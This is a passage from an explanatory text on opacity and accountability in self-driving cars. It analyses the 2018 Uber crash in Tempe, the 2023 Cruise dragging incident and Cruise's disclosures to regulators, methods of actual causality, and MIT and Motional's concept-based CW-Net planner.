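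A probe is a simple classifier that researchers attach to an inner layer of a model to see what information is available there. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image network and found that the probes' confidence diverged in the later layers between images with and without a collapsed lung. Among images without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher for those with a drain, which is consistent with a local shortcut. But *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that being able to read the hospital or scanner from a model's features does not prove that the model uses that information.

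Developers can also shape a network's internal features from the start of training. The method that performed best for Müller and Berens reserves one part of the network's internal representation for the disease and another for the confounding feature, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. Developers must label the confounding feature in the training images, so they must already suspect it. But Zech and colleagues learned that Mount Sinai used two makes of scanner only after their network had distinguished between the departments.

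## The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with lidar, radar, cameras and its own driving software. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software worked much like that of the invented car at the junction, passing conclusions from perception to classification, prediction and planning, and it kept a detailed event log.

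The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the findings, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software in more detail.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles an hour (72 kilometres an hour), and Herzberg was crossing from the left. The software used the label "other" for unknown objects.

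| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Estimated the object's speed |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stays still | Treated it as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | Treated it as new again |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between staying still and the left lane | Drove on |
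| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | Treated it as new again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Found it could no longer steer around, and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. It had slowed a little, mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

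### How a changed label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from a goal typical of its category and from its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", which it treated as stationary and ignored unless the object was directly in the car's way. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and started again.

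A rough calculation shows that the information this lost was enough to predict the collision. When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation. At 3.9 seconds before impact, with the car still 74 metres away, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from the kerb, going by the lane widths that the NTSB gives. She had covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or nearly 1.8 metres a second. If she continued in a straight line at that speed, after another 3.9 seconds she would be about 13 metres from the kerb and in the car's lane, which ran from roughly 10 to 14 metres.

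Whenever the software kept a label long enough to build up some history, the goal for that category led it to predict wrongly that the "vehicle", and later the "bicycle", would travel along the left lane.

Even with the label "pedestrian", the software might not have predicted the crossing. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its operator training covered jaywalkers, operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

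### Why the car did not brake

Uber had limited its software to a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which could build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond these limits, the software classed the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

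If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only when this would prevent the collision. If hard braking could at most make the impact less severe, the software instead sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than the late prediction. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. By a rough calculation, if it had braked at once within the software's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles an hour, because the deceleration would have built up so slowly. Uber later let deceleration build up four times as fast, and with that setting the impact speed would have been a little over 20 miles an hour. If the software had predicted about 2.3 seconds before impact that she would cross the car's path, the car could just barely have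 stopped within its original limits, and the situation would not have counted as an emergency.

### What the log settled and what it left open

Investigators could tell from the log when each sensor detected Herzberg, which labels and paths the software assigned to her, and what it planned to do. The log showed no sensor or system failure. Using the log and Uber's description of the software, investigators could identify the discarded history, the missing goal and the suppressed braking as design choices.

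Vasquez, the operator, said she had been attending to the tablet that showed the route and let her flag unusual events, but the tablet's log showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes. A streaming company's records showed that a television programme was playing on her phone throughout the trip. The inward-facing camera showed that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact.

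The forward-facing video could have misled investigators about how soon someone could have seen Herzberg. She becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the collision, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much further than the video suggested. In a police test, a driver could make out an officer with a bicycle from 194 metres away.

The investigators depended on Uber for much of this evidence. Uber supplied the data and a playback of the sensor recordings. The group that examined the automation had three members: an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff and a director from Volvo. The NTSB commonly involves companies because it needs their technical knowledge. Volvo's own recorders provided a separate check on the car's speed and movement, but not on the labels the software assigned.

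Neither document explains why the classifier gave each label. NTSB's final report gives two accounts of why "pedestrian" never appeared. Its factual section attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* likewise reported that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian away from one. But the NTSB report's analysis says the software could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks and only failed to assign them the goal of crossing. If the first account is right, a rule that people wrote prevented the correct label. The second seems more likely because it comes from the fuller analysis, and it would mean the classifier failed for reasons that nobody has published.

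Investigators could have looked for those reasons by rerunning the classifier with parts of the recorded scene altered, for example without the bicycle. Neither document describes such a test. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software, and reported that this version labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked in time. That version contained many changes, so the result does not show why the old one failed.

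*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) classifies lack of explainability as a limitation that can hide faults and make failures harder to trace, but is not directly hazardous. This fits the Tempe crash fairly well. The unexplained labels did harm because of a rule about tracking history, which Uber's engineers had written and could read. The engineers could also have seen from ordinary test logs that the labels were unstable, without knowing why. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend checking whether a network's outputs are physically plausible. Such a check would easily flag an object that changes from a vehicle into a bicycle within a few seconds.

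### When to brake for an uncertain object

Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable in itself. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Braking hard for false alarms would cause more of these rear-end crashes.

Let p be the probability that someone will be in the car's path, H the cost of hitting them, and F the cost of a false alarm. Braking is the better choice when

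p × H > (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged, when p is greater than F ÷ (F + H). Suppose that hitting a person is 49 times as bad as a needless emergency stop. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 50, so the car should brake whenever p is above 2%. This is a simplification, since it assumes that braking always prevents the collision and that the car has only one chance to decide.

The value of p depends on both the label and the predicted path. The following scores are invented because the NTSB's timeline includes labels but no scores.

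| Label | Score | Chance of entering the car's path if the label is right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Other | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Bicycle | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.099 |

A planner that uses all four possibilities gets a p of about 10%, five times the threshold, and brakes, while one that uses only the highest-scoring label gets 1% and drives on. "Pedestrian" has the lowest score in the table but contributes the most to the risk.

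Unstable scores make the decision harder. Suppose p alternates between 5% and 1% from one camera frame to the next. The average is 3%, so the car should brake. If it reacted to each frame separately, it would brake and release many times a second. Engineers can prevent this by requiring p to stay above the threshold for several frames in a row, but then the car in this example would never brake. Uber's software had a similar weakness, because it could use an object's movement only if the object's label stayed the same.

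Poor calibration causes errors even when the scores are steady. Suppose people enter the car's path in 4% of the cases for which the software calculates 1%. In 1,000 such cases, driving on would mean hitting 40 people, a loss of 40 × 49 = 1,960. Braking every time would mean 960 needless stops, a loss of 960. The software would drive on and incur about twice the loss. Engineers would need many similar encounters to tell 1% from 4% reliably, and they may have recorded very few people pushing bicycles across dark roads.

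The car can also wait for more data. At 74 metres, waiting one second would have left about 54 metres, and the car needed about 42 to stop within its limits. At 22 metres, the same wait would have used up almost all the remaining distance. Gentle braking is another option, and it has a lower threshold because a false alarm does less harm. If unnecessary gentle braking does a tenth as much harm as an unnecessary emergency stop, and it starts early enough to prevent the collision, the threshold falls from 2% to about 0.2%.

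### Acting safely without understanding the classifier

One safeguard is a second system that can brake regardless of the main software's output. The Volvo came with one, called City Safety, which detects pedestrians and cyclists and brakes automatically. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands.

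Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 miles an hour, the highest speed at which City Safety was designed to respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a test track with a real car and a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

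A second system helps only if it does not fail in the same situations as the first. City Safety also has to recognise people, so darkness or an unusual outline could cause both systems to fail at once.

Another kind of safeguard uses a braking rule that needs no label. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, includes a minimum distance to whatever is ahead. For a stationary obstacle it is

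d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b

where v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate before responding, and b the deceleration it can count on. At 20 metres a second, with a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a deceleration of 7, the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 31.5, or about 42 metres.

The formula works equally well for a pedestrian, a bicycle or a fallen tree, but only if the sensors have detected the obstacle and measured its distance correctly. It also applies only to obstacles in the car's path. Herzberg entered the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was some 28 metres away and already too close to stop within its limits. To brake earlier, the car would have had to treat any object near its lane as something that might move into it at walking pace, which would also make it slow down for many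 people who are only waiting at the kerb.

Engineers can also allow for measurement errors without knowing what causes them. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use a "perception contract", which bounds how far a perception model's estimates may be from the truth. They ran a car in a driving simulator, collected 5,000 pairs of true and estimated positions, and trained a second network to give the range of true positions that could have produced each estimate. The car then acts on the most dangerous position in that range. If the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead is 30 metres and the range is 22 to 35, the car behaves as if the distance were 22.

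Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if three conditions hold: the range always contains the true situation, the car would drive safely with perfect information, and any action that is safe in a more dangerous situation is also safe in a less dangerous one. They tested the method in 54 simulated drives behind another vehicle, most of them in fog or rain. All 54 drives were safe with perfect information, but 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane when it used ordinary camera perception. The correction prevented 33 of these failures and made the drives only 2.8% longer on average.

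In the other 12, the true situation had fallen outside the range. On new data, the range contained the true situation 91.2% of the time, which is far too low for a public road. A neural network produces the range, so it may fail in conditions that its training examples did not include. Bounds on position also would not have been enough in Tempe, where the main errors were in the label and the predicted path. The car would also have needed a bound on where an object of unknown type could move next.

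### What happened to Vasquez and Uber

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had lacked a safety department, a formal safety plan and a dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 the division had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, when they did watch, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

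Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour and with two people in each car. A camera system now sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person driving looked away for several seconds. The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the one-second delay. City Safety stayed on. Uber also set up a safety department. It planned to have a full safety management system (formal procedures for finding and controlling risks) in place by 2024, but sold the division to its competitor Aurora before then.

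In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson of Reuters. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

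Uber had to explain its conduct mainly to the NTSB, which can question companies and make recommendations but cannot punish anyone. US law also bars the use of the agency's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Arizona could have imposed conditions before the crash, but it did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator in the car. IEEE Spectrum reported that the state's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles had met only twice. When the NTSB published its report, other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

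### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. She calls this operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, in which automation left the crew with confusing information and little time.

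The NTSB's statement of probable cause seems at first to fit this pattern. It gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency only as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The statement covers the discarded tracking history only implicitly, as a problem that better risk assessment might have caught.

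However, Vasquez had more control than the operators Elish describes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez was not confused about the state of the car. She was watching a television programme she had started before the trip, against a rule she had learned in training, so it is fair to hold her partly responsible.

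Elish's argument is stronger when applied to the job Uber had given Vasquez. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber relied on her to respond in the emergencies in which its software limited its own response. It had also removed the colleague who might have kept her attentive, and it seldom checked whether she was watching the road. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was predictable and avoidable.

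The idea of a moral crumple zone describes the criminal case better than it describes the NTSB's findings. The NTSB listed Vasquez's conduct first among the causes, but it devoted most of its analysis to Uber and the regulators, and it traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. The courts dealt only with Vasquez. She deserved some blame, but she was the only person sentenced for a death that Uber's engineers and managers could have prevented in several ways.

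## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She was seriously injured. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Unlike Uber's test car in Tempe, it had no operator behind the wheel who could have stopped it.

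Most of the public evidence comes from a filing by Cruise (2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what the company told regulators and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two documents' timelines and criticised the car's design.

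### From the crosswalk to the second stop

The taxi and a Nissan in the lane to its left had been waiting at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The woman entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the taxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic ahead of her.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
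|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the taxi is going about 5.5 miles an hour |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane; the taxi is going about 13.5 miles an hour |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles an hour without braking |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software loses track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.5 metres) ahead |
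| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again and reaches 7.7 miles an hour |
| 5.8 | The software registers a wheel problem and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The perception model worked well until the Nissan hit the woman, tracking her for about 35 seconds and labelling her correctly. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the planner only checked whether either would get in the taxi's way.

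Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allows a driver 2 to 3 seconds to notice and react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, a total of at least 3.1 seconds. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. A computer can react faster, and Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's summary, which says the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, about two seconds before she landed.

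Koopman is more critical, pointing out that the taxi sped up by about 8 miles an hour while the woman was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. He also objects that Exponent excuses the car for reacting no faster than a person, when the industry promotes such cars for their fast reactions.

### Why the taxi moved again

When Cruise's software detected a collision, it chose a response based on its estimates of how severe the collision was and which side of the car had been hit. The car would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but after a side collision it would make an "outermost lane stop", pulling over out of traffic.

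The software worked out the location of the impact from the positions it had tracked just beforehand. At that moment the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even the wrong response should have left it where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software directed the taxi to a stopping place further on. The taxi could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped after 20 because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them, but didn't label or track them.

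The pull-over rule was meant for side collisions, where it was reasonable because a car that blocks traffic afterward can cause another crash. It was dangerous here because its input was wrong and the software did not check that the space under the car was clear.

Unlike in Tempe, the software's classification of the pedestrian did not affect this manoeuvre, because after a collision it treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a possible person, whether or not it had recognised one. Its mistake about her position did affect the manoeuvre.

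A human driver would have seen the Nissan hit a woman a few metres away, felt an impact, and noticed that she was no longer in view. The obvious conclusion is that she might be under the car. Exponent says that an alert driver would have investigated before continuing. The taxi had recorded much of the same information, but its software no longer connected the woman it had been tracking with the object it had hit.

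The inequality for braking in the Tempe case also applies to a car that has stopped and could move again. Suppose dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. The car should then wait if the chance that someone is underneath it is above 1 in 1,001. After the car has hit something that might be a person, its estimate of that chance could hardly be so low.

The taxi waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. He suspects that Cruise designed it to clear the road quickly because earlier robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets. He also thinks that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact.

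### Actual causality

Exponent calls the side-collision error the root cause of the second movement, and the map error a contributing factor. One way to test such a ranking is to use actual causality, a method for deciding which events caused a particular outcome, rather than what usually causes such outcomes.

The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened but for the candidate cause. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) links this test to the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, and applies it to an invented collision between an overtaking car and an accelerating one. Both drivers' actions were necessary for the crash, so the test does not settle how to divide the blame between them.

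The but-for test fails when there is a backup cause. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the test wrongly finds that her throw was not a cause. A widely used definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern avoids this with three conditions:

1. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually occurred.
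2. If one changes the candidate, while holding some set of other facts (possibly none) as they actually were, the outcome does not occur.
3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the second condition.

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws.

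For the Cruise crash, let S be 1 if the software recorded a side collision, E be 1 if the map had the lane edge wrong, and D be 1 if the taxi dragged the woman. On Exponent's account, once the taxi had hit her,

D = S × E

S, E and D were all 1. Changing S to 0 gives an emergency stop, and changing E to 0 leaves the taxi in a lane where it was allowed to stop. Either change makes D 0, so both errors were causes, and neither was more of a cause than the other. There may still be a good practical reason for Exponent's ranking, because recording a frontal collision would have kept the taxi still in any lane, while a correct map would have kept it still on this street but not if it had been in a middle lane.

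Suppose Cruise had also written a backup rule that moved the car out of traffic after it had stood still for one second. Correcting either error would then only have delayed the dragging, so neither error would count as a cause under the but-for test. Under Halpern's definition, we can hold fixed the fact that the backup rule never took effect, and both errors count as causes again.

The answer depends on which equations people choose. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) applies actual causality to a crash involving Uber, Volvo and a driver. In one of its models, the driver has no influence on the outcome and so can't be a cause or be held accountable. The NTSB found that an attentive operator could have made a difference in Tempe, and a model that reflected this finding would give a different answer. The Cruise equation above relies on Exponent's summary because Exponent's detailed account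 of the post-collision software is blacked out.

Real driving software also has far more than two variables, and any object in any camera frame might have contributed to a crash. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), by Khen Elimelech and colleagues at King's College London, describes an automatic search for causes in systems whose software controls physical machines. The search starts from a failed run and looks for the events that explain the failure. The paper's running example is an autonomous car on a track with obstacles.

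A numerical measure of causal responsibility guides the search. It is usually defined as 1 ÷ (1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. If 11 people vote unanimously for a proposal, five would have to switch before each remaining vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The two errors in the Cruise crash each have a responsibility of 1.

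*Why do self-driving cars crash?*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports the team's claim that the search needs orders of magnitude less computation than a baseline algorithm. The article also repeats the team's claim that researchers had previously tried actual causality only on image classifiers. That seems too strong, since the paper cites earlier work that used actual causality to analyse the trajectories of such systems.

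A car on an obstacle track is much simpler than a junction with a hit-and-run driver, so the efficiency claim may not hold for a real crash. Like any rerun of a recorded crash, the method also needs data and software that usually only the manufacturer has. Even a successful search may show only that losing track of the woman led to the dragging, not why the network lost track of her.

### What Cruise told regulators

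Cruise knew about the dragging before it briefed anyone in government. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineering director told colleagues in a chat that the car had moved after the collision, and confirmed that he believed the woman had been under it. Cruise discussed the dragging at two leadership meetings before the briefings, and 109 people attended at least one of them. By 6:28 a.m. staff also had a 45-second video of the dragging.

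| Audience | What Cruise disclosed about the dragging |
|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator | Did not mention it at a meeting on 3 October, where the video kept cutting out; sent the full video that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | Did not mention it at a meeting on 3 October; uploaded the full video on 13 October |
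| CPUC, which licenses paid rides | Did not mention it by telephone on 3 October; sent the full video on 19 October, with a written account that left out the dragging |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | Played the full video on 3 October and confirmed the movement when officials asked |
| Reporters | Showed a video that left it out, and said that the car had stopped immediately |

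Cruise's staff had planned to play the video and wait for questions. In notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, a company lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue", but nobody raised it with the regulator. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, on 3 and 10 October, although the rules required a description of events after the crash. A paralegal filed both reports and said he had not known about the dragging when he drafted the first. Cruise included it in the third report, on 3 November, after pressure from GM.

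The DMV says the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended said Cruise had played the full video, and a forensic examination of the presenter's computer could not determine which version was shown. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played or tried to play the full video, and found no proof that anyone meant to mislead regulators. It argues that hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense when Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA the same day.

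This is a reasonable argument, but Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors and no regulators. It also heard second-hand accounts that a Cruise participant was relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. Cruise clearly omitted the dragging deliberately when it spoke to reporters. Senior managers decided that morning not to correct the company's statement, and the communications team kept telling journalists well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately.

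### The penalties, and the model's share of the failure

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement and that the car's behaviour suggested Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise then paused all driverless operations, recalled the software in 950 cars and later cut 24% of its workforce. In January 2024 it publicly accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and said that its chief executive and several other senior managers had left.

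The CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and making misleading public statements. Cruise offered to pay $75,000 to settle. In late January 2024 that offer was still awaiting approval, and NHTSA, the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission had open investigations or inquiries.

The model contributed to the woman's injuries, but hardly at all to the failure of accountability afterwards. Regulators needed to know that the car had moved with a person underneath it, and anyone could see that in the video without understanding a neural network. The San Francisco officials noticed this when they watched the full video and immediately asked about it. By noon on 3 October, Cruise's engineers had also charted the car's movements from its recorded data.

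Opacity is a more plausible obstacle to explaining why the software lost track of the woman after the Nissan hit her. Exponent reported that little of her was visible to the lidar just before impact, but most of the details in the published version of its analysis are blacked out as confidential business information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the engineers fully understood the failure. This secrecy is also a form of opacity, and a regulator with the power to demand the full analysis could remove it.

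Koopman thinks poor communication, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. The DMV's order only partly supports him, because its first ground was the car's behaviour. Full disclosure on 3 October would have removed the second ground, but the DMV could still have suspended the permits on the first.

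## A self-driving car that displays its reasons while driving

After the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, investigators read the cars' logs to learn what the software had concluded. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, a robotaxi developer, have built a planner that gives people in the car some of this information while the car is moving. They published the planner, called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. A screen shows the planned path and a few labels, such as "Close to cyclist", each with a percentage. The researchers say the labels are faithful explanations because the planner can choose a path only by using them.

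Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described the design in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. The *Nature* paper has the same title but reports different studies of how well people predict the car's behaviour.

### How the original planner chooses a path

CW-Net is a modified version of an experimental Motional planner. This planner does not receive camera images. Its input is a description of the scene, containing the map, the route, and the objects that the perception model has detected. A scene encoder, H, converts the description into a list of numbers, h. A path generator, G, proposes several candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ. A second encoder, E, combines h with each candidate to produce another list of numbers, zᵢ, which represents that path in that scene. Finally, a reward layer, R, converts each zᵢ into a single number:

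rᵢ = R(zᵢ), where zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ)

The car follows the path with the highest reward, which is an estimate of how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do. The researchers trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour instead of having engineers write one. An engineer can therefore see that the planner gave braking a higher reward than driving on, but not why it did.

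### Basing the decision on named concepts

CW-Net replaces R with two new layers. A concept classifier, C, converts each zᵢ into a short list of scores, one for each concept. A new reward layer, R′, calculates the reward from those scores alone:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ))

The car again follows the path with the highest reward. CW-Net is a type of concept-bottleneck model, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named in 2020. Such a model first estimates named features, then calculates its output from those estimates. A bird classifier, for example, might estimate wing colour and beak shape before it names the species. Kenny writes on his website that the research shows such models are useful in self-driving cars.

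An invented example with two concepts shows how the choice works. A car approaches a van stopped in its lane. R′ adds the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" to half the score for "Close to another vehicle". The percentages come from the same formula as the pedestrian score of 0.73 in the small network described earlier.

| Candidate path | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Close to another vehicle" | Reward |
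|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2.0 (88%) | −1.0 (27%) | 1.5 |
| Keep going | 0.5 (62%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0.75 |
| Steer around | −0.5 (38%) | 1.0 (73%) | 0 |

The car brakes. It would have kept going if the first score for braking had been below 1.25, or about 78%.

The researchers trained C and R′ together and left H, G and E unchanged. The training data contained 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. One part of the loss penalised C when its output didn't match the labels for the type of situation in each training scene. The other part penalised R′ for giving a low reward to the path that the original planner had chosen. CW-Net therefore learned to imitate the original planner's decisions while basing its own on the concept scores.

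In the preprint's simulations, built from a large collection of driving data called nuPlan, the two planners differed by less than 1% on every measure of driving. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in a nuPlan competition but was slightly weak at moving off from a standstill. The researchers saw this as an opportunity to study explanations of bad driving.

### What the explanation is faithful to

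In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, argues that the explanations are causally faithful because the concepts directly determine how the car drives. If the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, and the screen can show which one. Unlike a heat map, CW-Net's concept scores are a step in the decision itself, so the car can display them without extra runs of the network.

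This argument is sound for the last step of the calculation, but the earlier layers are as opaque as they were in the original planner. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can explain a stop by the scene's resemblance to training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but can't explain why the scenes register as similar.

The screen also displays scores only for the chosen path, although the car chose that path because its reward was higher than those of the other paths. In the example, the driver would see 88% and 27%. To learn that the car would have kept going if the first figure had been below 78%, the driver would also need the scores for "Keep going" and the formula for R′.

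The explanation also applies only to CW-Net, not to the original planner it imitates. That is enough for a driver whose car runs CW-Net, but an engineer who wanted to understand the original planner would be relying on an imitation, which Rudin warned against. Two planners can have nearly the same average results and still choose different paths in a particular scene.

The concepts' names may be misleading too. All the rows in the table describe the same street and the same van. If C's scores depended only on the kind of situation the car was in, every path would have the same scores and the same reward, and the planner could not choose between them. The scores must therefore also contain information about the paths. Some of this information fits the names, since a car that steers around a van is arguably no longer approaching it. But CW-Net drives about as well as a planner that could use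 everything in zᵢ, so its scores probably contain more information than their names describe.

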